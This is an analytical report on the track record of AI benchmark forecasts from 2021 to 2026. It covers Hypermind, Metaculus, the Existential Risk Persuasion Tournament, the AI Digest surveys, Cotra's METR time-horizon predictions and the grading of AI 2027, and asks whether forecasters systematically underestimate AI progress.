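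The cap probably explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, said his MATH forecast was not as wide as the platform allowed. He thought there was about a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any distribution. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that more freedom would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. Lifland was already an experienced forecaster, and his *Personal forecasting retrospective* reports an average Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.23 over 139 earlier questions, compared with a median of 0.301 for other forecasters.

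Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team that had come first on another forecasting platform for two seasons. Samotsvety forecast the MATH record for 2026, using software that had no cap and let it draw any distribution. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team had thought it about 75% likely that no system would do as well as Minerva even by 2026.

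The forecasters had very little to extrapolate from because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, and the slow gains from model size turned out to be a poor guide. Steinhardt noted in his July 2022 forecast, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, that the largest Minerva model was 8.7 times the size of the next largest but scored only 7 points higher. Taking the most common of many answers added almost 17 points.

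The forecasters could have looked at how scores on other benchmarks changed after release. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that the record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One such case doesn't make a 50% score on MATH likely, but it is a good reason to give that outcome a few per cent probability.

### Steinhardt forecasts the second year

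After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He spent an hour on them with his research group and published the step-by-step reasoning.

He began with the trend on MATH. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by June 2023. Records on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first large jump, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast:

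50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71%.

He then estimated that Minerva might gain 8 points from a better method than majority vote for choosing among its answers, about 5 from more training on mathematics, and 3 to 5 from better use of written working. He put the median gain at 21 points if a large company tried to improve the model, which again gave a forecast of 71%.

He also estimated the chance of no significant progress, starting from how often leading language models were released. Six had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He lowered his estimate to 12% after considering work aimed specifically at mathematics. He then raised his overall forecast slightly because he had forecast too low before and the Metaculus median was 74%.

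For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models were strong in different places. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 scientific subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model as good as the better of the two on every subject would therefore gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

and reach 74.2% with no new idea at all. Adding a year of somewhat slower progress brought him to the low eighties.

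| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MATH, Steinhardt had put a third of his probability below 66% and half below 73%. The result, 69.6%, was about halfway between those scores, which puts it at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) describes both his and Metaculus's forecasts as well calibrated, and ranks Metaculus slightly ahead.

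He acknowledged that two results are too few to establish calibration. The MATH result also depended on the question's rules. The record-setting research included a better method of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but those points didn't count because the method was trained on data the question did not allow. With them, the result would have been near his 68th percentile. He would still have done well, but his forecast would have been too low instead of too high.

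His reasoning held up well for an hour's work. GPT-4, which set both records, was larger and better trained, as he had thought possible. He had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data. He also had not considered that a new model might be worse in some respect, and GPT-4 had received much less extra training on mathematics than Minerva.

The Hypermind forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, and the result was far outside their range. Their median of 72.5% was below the score one could have reached by combining Chinchilla and Minerva. Flan-PaLM passed that median in October 2022, two months after their forecasts closed. They had a month longer than Steinhardt and could have read his published criticism of their number. But on MATH they did better than Steinhardt, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

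Forecasters in this second round did not have to predict Minerva's score, because Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July, four days after Google published it. With the record at 50%, they knew that the new methods worked and could estimate how much further scores would rise. This is much easier than predicting a jump from 7%, so the better forecasts of 2022 are weak evidence that people had become better at predicting breakthroughs.

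*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the experts then improved. The evidence about experts is thin. Steinhardt explained that the first-year expert opinions he had in mind came from hallway conversations, while the second-year opinions were formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. Experts may therefore have improved mostly because they were asked to write down numbers.

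### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

The second exercise was much broader. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, and Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

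For each question, the analysis measured the percentile at which the outcome fell in the Metaculus forecast when the question closed. It reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress. The percentiles were spread evenly across all 69 questions, so there was no sign that forecasters overestimated or underestimated progress overall.

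Benchmark scores were higher than the Metaculus forecasts, while computing power and the number of papers were lower. Economic measures were also somewhat lower, but chance could explain that difference.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a test. Suppose half of all results are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of their forecasts, and the other half evenly between the 0th and 50th. Together they cover the whole range evenly, so the forecaster appears calibrated, even though every forecast was too low in the first group and too high in the second. The lack of an overall bias on Metaculus therefore doesn't show that its benchmark forecasts are unbiased.

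The overestimates are harder to interpret. Many of the computing questions concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. So the forecasters may have predicted AI progress correctly but misjudged how closely these quantities follow it.

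The forecasts were not very precise either. Open Philanthropy used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Within the tournament, though, forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Having more forecasters made no visible difference, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

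When Metaculus was too optimistic, more results fell below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th. The largest misses included computing and economic questions as well as text and image benchmarks, and the analysis found no common cause. None of them resembled the Minerva case, where a paper on the last day changed the answer.

Most of the resolved questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, and 42 of the 111 questions had not resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The analysis therefore provides little evidence of how well the same forecasters did while language models were improving most visibly.

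### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the third exercise from June to October 2022. It mainly covered the risk of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, but included shorter-term questions so that some forecasts could be scored within a few years. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, and could revise them again after the organisers merged teams of both kinds. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

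By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about AI systems' test results. Three covered scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the fourth was about what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group of forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

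| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster can give a low probability to what actually happens and still be perfectly calibrated. For example, someone who divides her probability evenly among ten possible outcomes gives 10% to whichever occurs. The low probabilities here count against the forecasters because they underestimated progress on all four questions. The benchmark scores were higher than they expected, and the gold medal came sooner. The gap between the two groups is also informative because both answered the same questions.

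The experts' lead may depend on very few people. Most of the 89 experts worked on other subjects, and Hadshar counts only five AI specialists on one of the tournament's long-range AI questions and nine on another. Some of the lead may also have come from learning of a new result sooner. Superforecasters' initial forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspects that the AI experts knew of it in time to use it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

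The experts may also have expected more of technology in general. Experts on climate technology predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and less accurate, about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. These errors explain how the two groups could have almost the same accuracy over all the questions despite the experts' clear lead on AI. They don't show that the AI specialists were merely lucky, because the climate experts were different people.

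The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. They would have predicted MATH scores poorly. The no-change rule would have left the record at 50.3%, nearly 20 points too low within a year. Extrapolating Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month would have taken it to about 120% by June 2024.

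### Why the tournament's forecasters expected slow progress

Each team had to write down its main arguments. The arguments Hadshar collected are mostly about when advanced AI will arrive, which is harder to predict than a benchmark score, but the same beliefs would also lower a benchmark forecast.

Several teams stressed that earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic. People had been promising thinking machines for about 75 years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 had mostly been too early. One team also wrote that Metaculus had an optimistic bias about technology, but an earlier review of 64 resolved AI questions on the site had found only weak and inconclusive evidence that it expected progress too soon. Open Philanthropy later found the opposite error on benchmarks. AI's progress on earlier exams would have been a better guide to a multiple-choice exam than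 failed predictions of human-like machines.

Another argument was that the last part of a problem is the hardest. One team gave the example of driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. This may be true of a benchmark's last few points, where faulty questions also limit scores. But the argument is less useful for predicting progress in the middle of the scale, where the S-curve is steepest and the record on MMLU rose from 67.5% to 86.4% in about a year.

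Some forecasters doubted that companies would keep paying for larger models, and people with that doubt also tend to expect lower benchmark scores. One team pointed out that if the trend in spending continued, a single training run would cost $200 billion by about 2023 or 2024, more than even the largest companies could afford. The trend did have to slow, but the level at which it would slow didn't follow from that argument. Superforecasters and experts both ended up predicting that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, though the experts had started much higher and came down after discussion. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

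The teams knew the argument that their forecasts were too low. One team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", and another participant cited Steinhardt's first results on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Yet argument alone seems to have changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on long-run risks. The superforecasters did change their MATH forecasts, but they had a new score to consider.

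## Have forecasts for 2025 and 2026 been better?

Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were far better than those of 2021, but the evidence comes mainly from one large survey. Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again, though none has missed as badly as the first forecast on MATH. There are only a few 2026 forecasts to check, and most don't resolve until 31 December.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

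In late 2024 AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, began asking people what AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the answers.

About 73% of the respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

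Five questions were about benchmarks, including two not yet described in this report, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The code supplied at the start scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a system that beats that solution scores above 1.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain | Actual gain | 80% intervals containing the result |
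|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16.3 | 9.2 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 | 47 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 | 16.7 | 76.5% |

The worst miss was on Cybench, where the record rose 1.7 times as far as the median forecaster expected. By comparison, the record on MATH rose more than seven times as far as expected in the first year of the Hypermind contest. The errors also varied in direction. SWE-bench Verified ended seven points below the forecast, a large error given that forecasters had expected a gain of 16 points and the actual gain was 9.

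Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. They gave 684 usable ranges for the five benchmarks, and 81% of them contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. However, all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so the survey tested calibration on only five outcomes. The share for OSWorld may also be slightly wrong, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

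The forecast for FrontierMath was less accurate than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The near-perfect 40% forecast therefore came from combining earlier answers that tended to be too low with later ones that tended to be too high.

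The starting score was also not quite comparable with the result. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the result came from Epoch AI's runs, in which o3 scored no more than 18.7%. In Epoch AI's runs alone, the record rose by 22 points during the year.

### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many wrote that the tasks looked hard, without working out how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a system that wins hacking competitions would invite scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reimplemented, eight more than the median forecast implied.

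Respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified argued that reasoning models were well suited to programming, that companies trained their models for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly in the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI's analyst broadly agreed and was puzzled that the record stopped at 81%. Faulty tasks seemed an unlikely explanation, because other studies had put the error rate at 5–10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

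OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of about 83.6%, which makes faulty tasks a better explanation than they seemed. Models may have solved problems beyond that ceiling by remembering published solutions. The forecasters predicted the shape of the curve correctly, but if the audit is right, their median forecast of 88% was higher than any system was likely to score without remembered solutions.

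The OSWorld forecasts varied mostly because respondents disagreed about the test itself. Those with high forecasts thought its tasks were engineering problems that enough effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a good understanding of images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI's analyst found the second argument overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though few people knew this at the time. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also pointed out that a July update altered most of the tasks and that about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so scores from before and after the update are hard to compare.

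Epoch AI's analyst was further off on FrontierMath than the survey's median respondent. In May 2025 the analyst expected the record to clearly pass 50% by December, and still thinks a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half were graduate level and a quarter were research level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems should have scored close to 75%.

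The result was 40.7%. The analyst later identified two errors. The first was relying on the three levels, which were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without working through the mathematics. The second was reading too much into o3's sudden jump, as many of the respondents who answered after it also did.

### Who did well in 2025

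Ajeya Cotra came third, although she registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath. Peter Wildeford, an established forecaster, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the ranks of three of its staff: Jonas Vollmer was 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo also answered before the o3 announcement, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his rank private because he decided how the questions resolved.

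The three did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than forecast. They did worst where they overestimated progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench. A general belief in fast progress doesn't explain their success. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and not statistically significant.

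The result for RE-Bench was 1.13. In their explanations, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than others did. Those who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave little reasoning, and one called the answer a naive guess. Those who forecast 1.2 or more stressed that companies would train hard for such tasks and that the tasks give quick feedback. Some forecast more than 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven problems, apparently without checking whether such a score could occur.

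This is weak evidence for a rule, however. Epoch AI notes that people who extrapolated the past rate reached different answers and often didn't say which data they had used. The RE-Bench result also comes from only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The survey has only ten resolved questions, so a high rank depends a good deal on luck.

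Respondents were less accurate on the rest of the survey than on benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One cause was an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But tripling a better starting value of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

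Three further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models, and all three resolved Yes. The median probabilities were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Someone who had answered 50% to each would have had a slightly better Brier score. (A fourth question, on persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category.)

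### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

On 14 January, Cotra published several forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including a median of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

She started from the trend between 2019 and 2025, when the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Two doublings from 4 hours 49 minutes give about 19 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. At the end of January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do.

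Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The increase from 4.8 hours was 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to reach 24 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

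She gave little weight to the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain, and was more impressed by the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people over eight hours at least some of the time, and it solved four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

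In the same Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra gave a reason the time horizon might soon grow faster than exponentially. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as fixing a bug, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to split up. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

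METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. If this means about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the record is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, and her median was clearly too low.

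Her March guess may turn out too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the reported pace. Astra appeared in September, so the trend would reach 100 hours early in 2027, unless a newer model is already well ahead of it.

A forecast of how fast the time horizon grows is easier to check than a forecast of its length, because the length is more uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if those estimates were systematically too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours might really be anything from 17 to 92. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant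 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Cotra also listed tasks that she thought AI would probably not manage by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four out of five of them. One was to win the strategy game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the original Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. This is fast progress towards Cotra's standard but does not yet meet it, because models would have to match top players at the sequel.

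### The ECI forecast and the change of method

Cotra's other main forecast was that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169. This was almost pure extrapolation, since the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the forecast. Those five points amount to about four months of progress at Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year.

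In the same month, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so the forecast and the result come from different methods. The change is too small to explain the five-point miss. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The change for one model can be larger than the average, though. The cut-off for near-perfect scores that Tim H questioned matters most for the newest models, because they have the most scores near 100%. The record probably beat Cotra's forecast, but the exact margin is uncertain.

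AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. It closed on 25 January. A market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, copies the survey's question about the ECI. In April, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* showed these probabilities:

| Highest score in 2026 | Probability |
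|---|---|
| below 165 | 10% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

A final score of 174 would fall at about the 50th percentile of this forecast. The traders therefore did better than Cotra, but they had three more months of evidence, including the release that made her revise her other forecast. The record may also rise again before the end of December.

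Under the market's rules, if the method changes, the question still resolves by the latest official scores, and the person who settles it may adjust them only if their meaning has changed. A one-point shift hardly requires an adjustment, but it could decide which bracket wins, because 174 is one point below the next bracket.

### An expert panel on METR's time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

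The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median and within 25 minutes of the other two.

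The size of the error depends on which trend the panel should have used. The median forecast had the time horizon growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. Doubling every four months would bring the horizon to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panelists may not have reasoned from these trends, but there was already good evidence of faster growth when they made their forecasts.

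Their longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months even at the slower pace.

The same institute had seen low forecasts before, on a set of hard programming problems covered in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the Mythos result is one surprise, and a forecaster's intervals could have included it if they were wide enough. The medians alone don't show how confident the panelists were.

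### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. It includes many checkable predictions. Because a scenario describes only one possible course of events, slower progress would not necessarily show that its authors' median forecasts were wrong. The scenario is still useful for checking whether forecasts can overestimate progress, because it assumed faster progress than most forecasters expected.

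*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimates that overall progress ran at roughly 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. It compares the predicted and actual time for each result, so a score expected after eight months that took twelve would count as 8/12, or 67%, of the predicted pace.

That number depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category and then across categories. A simple average of the fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. All three figures are below 100%, so the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but how much faster is unclear. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised their own estimate from 65% to about 75%.

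The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's revised task set and results for new models such as Opus 4.6, which had also changed Cotra's mind.

A bigger revision followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

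Progress can be behind the scenario on the earlier measure and ahead on this one, because the 75% grade covers how far AI had come by the middle of 2026, while the November estimate covers how much AI is speeding up its own development now. The November estimate is also much less certain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same 80% share would then put AI's speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

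## Do forecasters systematically underpredict, or are their misses remembered selectively?

Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021. People disagree about whether forecasters are consistently biased and should raise every estimate, or whether people just keep retelling a few large surprises. Of the benchmark forecasts described so far whose deadlines have passed, 18 were too low and nine were too high. But the whole imbalance comes from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, most of which were about those same two tests.

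### The evidence for a bias

Hypermind's paid participants, Metaculus users, and the superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were recruited in quite different ways, but all tended to set their benchmark forecasts too low. A general distrust of new technology is unlikely to explain this, because some of these forecasters guessed too high on other questions. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the real figure was 0.01 million.

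A bias confined to one subject would not be unusual. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas.

More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. He forecast a record of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026, though Epoch AI had repaired the test in between. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive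 programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but the record reached 53% a year early.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI researchers made a far larger error about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

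There are also plausible reasons for forecasts to be too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% as only two points will expect too little progress next time, because in logits it is a step of 0.71, almost as large as the step from 10% to 20% (0.81) and more than three times the step from 10% to 12% (0.20).

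Yet the error depends heavily on who is forecasting. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected FrontierMath to reach 40% by the end of 2025, and they were almost exactly right. Most of the LEAP panel, answering months later, expected it to be below 40% even at the end of 2026.

### The evidence for selective memory

Some later accounts make forecasters' records look worse than they were. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Steinhardt's 2021 contest as covering two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The contest covered four, and the forecast for one of the omitted two, which used altered images, was too high. The survey also states that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023, but the MATH result it cites was slightly below Steinhardt's median, at his 41st percentile.

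News coverage can have the same effect. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) appeared under a headline ending "They were all wrong." But experts in the Persuasion Tournament had given a 43.5% probability to the actual outcome on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

Forecasts that come out about right attract less attention. Open Philanthropy checked 34 resolved questions from a Metaculus series of late 2019 and early 2020 and found no bias in either direction, though there were too few questions to judge the benchmark ones separately. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, while his political and cultural ones mostly failed. This is one essay, already well known for its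 accuracy, so it doesn't show how common such forecasts are.

Failed predictions of fast progress are also easy to find. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 one-year predictions that the report has graded since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 22 of the misses, the predicted event did not happen in time. One was a 2023 prediction that self-improving agents would far surpass existing records in a complex environment within a year. In the other miss, investment in humanoid robots more than doubled after the report predicted it would tail off.

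AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions. Four of the five it had settled by September had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Neither list can show that people usually expect too much. A simple prediction that something will happen can be wrong only if it doesn't happen, so nearly every miss will look like optimism. The lists also leave out probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger counts a hit for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, because an AI earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had a bet with him on this, wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's probability was 16%.

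Christiano also said that a medal should give Yudkowsky's opinion twice the weight of his own, and that no medal should give his own opinion 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's. Those factors fit probabilities of about 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, since 16/8 = 2 and 92/84 ≈ 1.1. Both men therefore thought a medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky got the "hit" because he gave it the higher probability.

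### Questions that can resolve early only as Yes

Any tally made before the deadlines have passed is also biased. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve Yes on any day until then, but normally it can resolve No only at the deadline. A tally of resolved questions in 2026 will therefore include only the events that happened quickly.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 50% to each of ten such questions. Five of the events then happen by the deadline, three of them before the end of 2026.

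| Date of the count | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open | Yes as a share of resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| End of 2028 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
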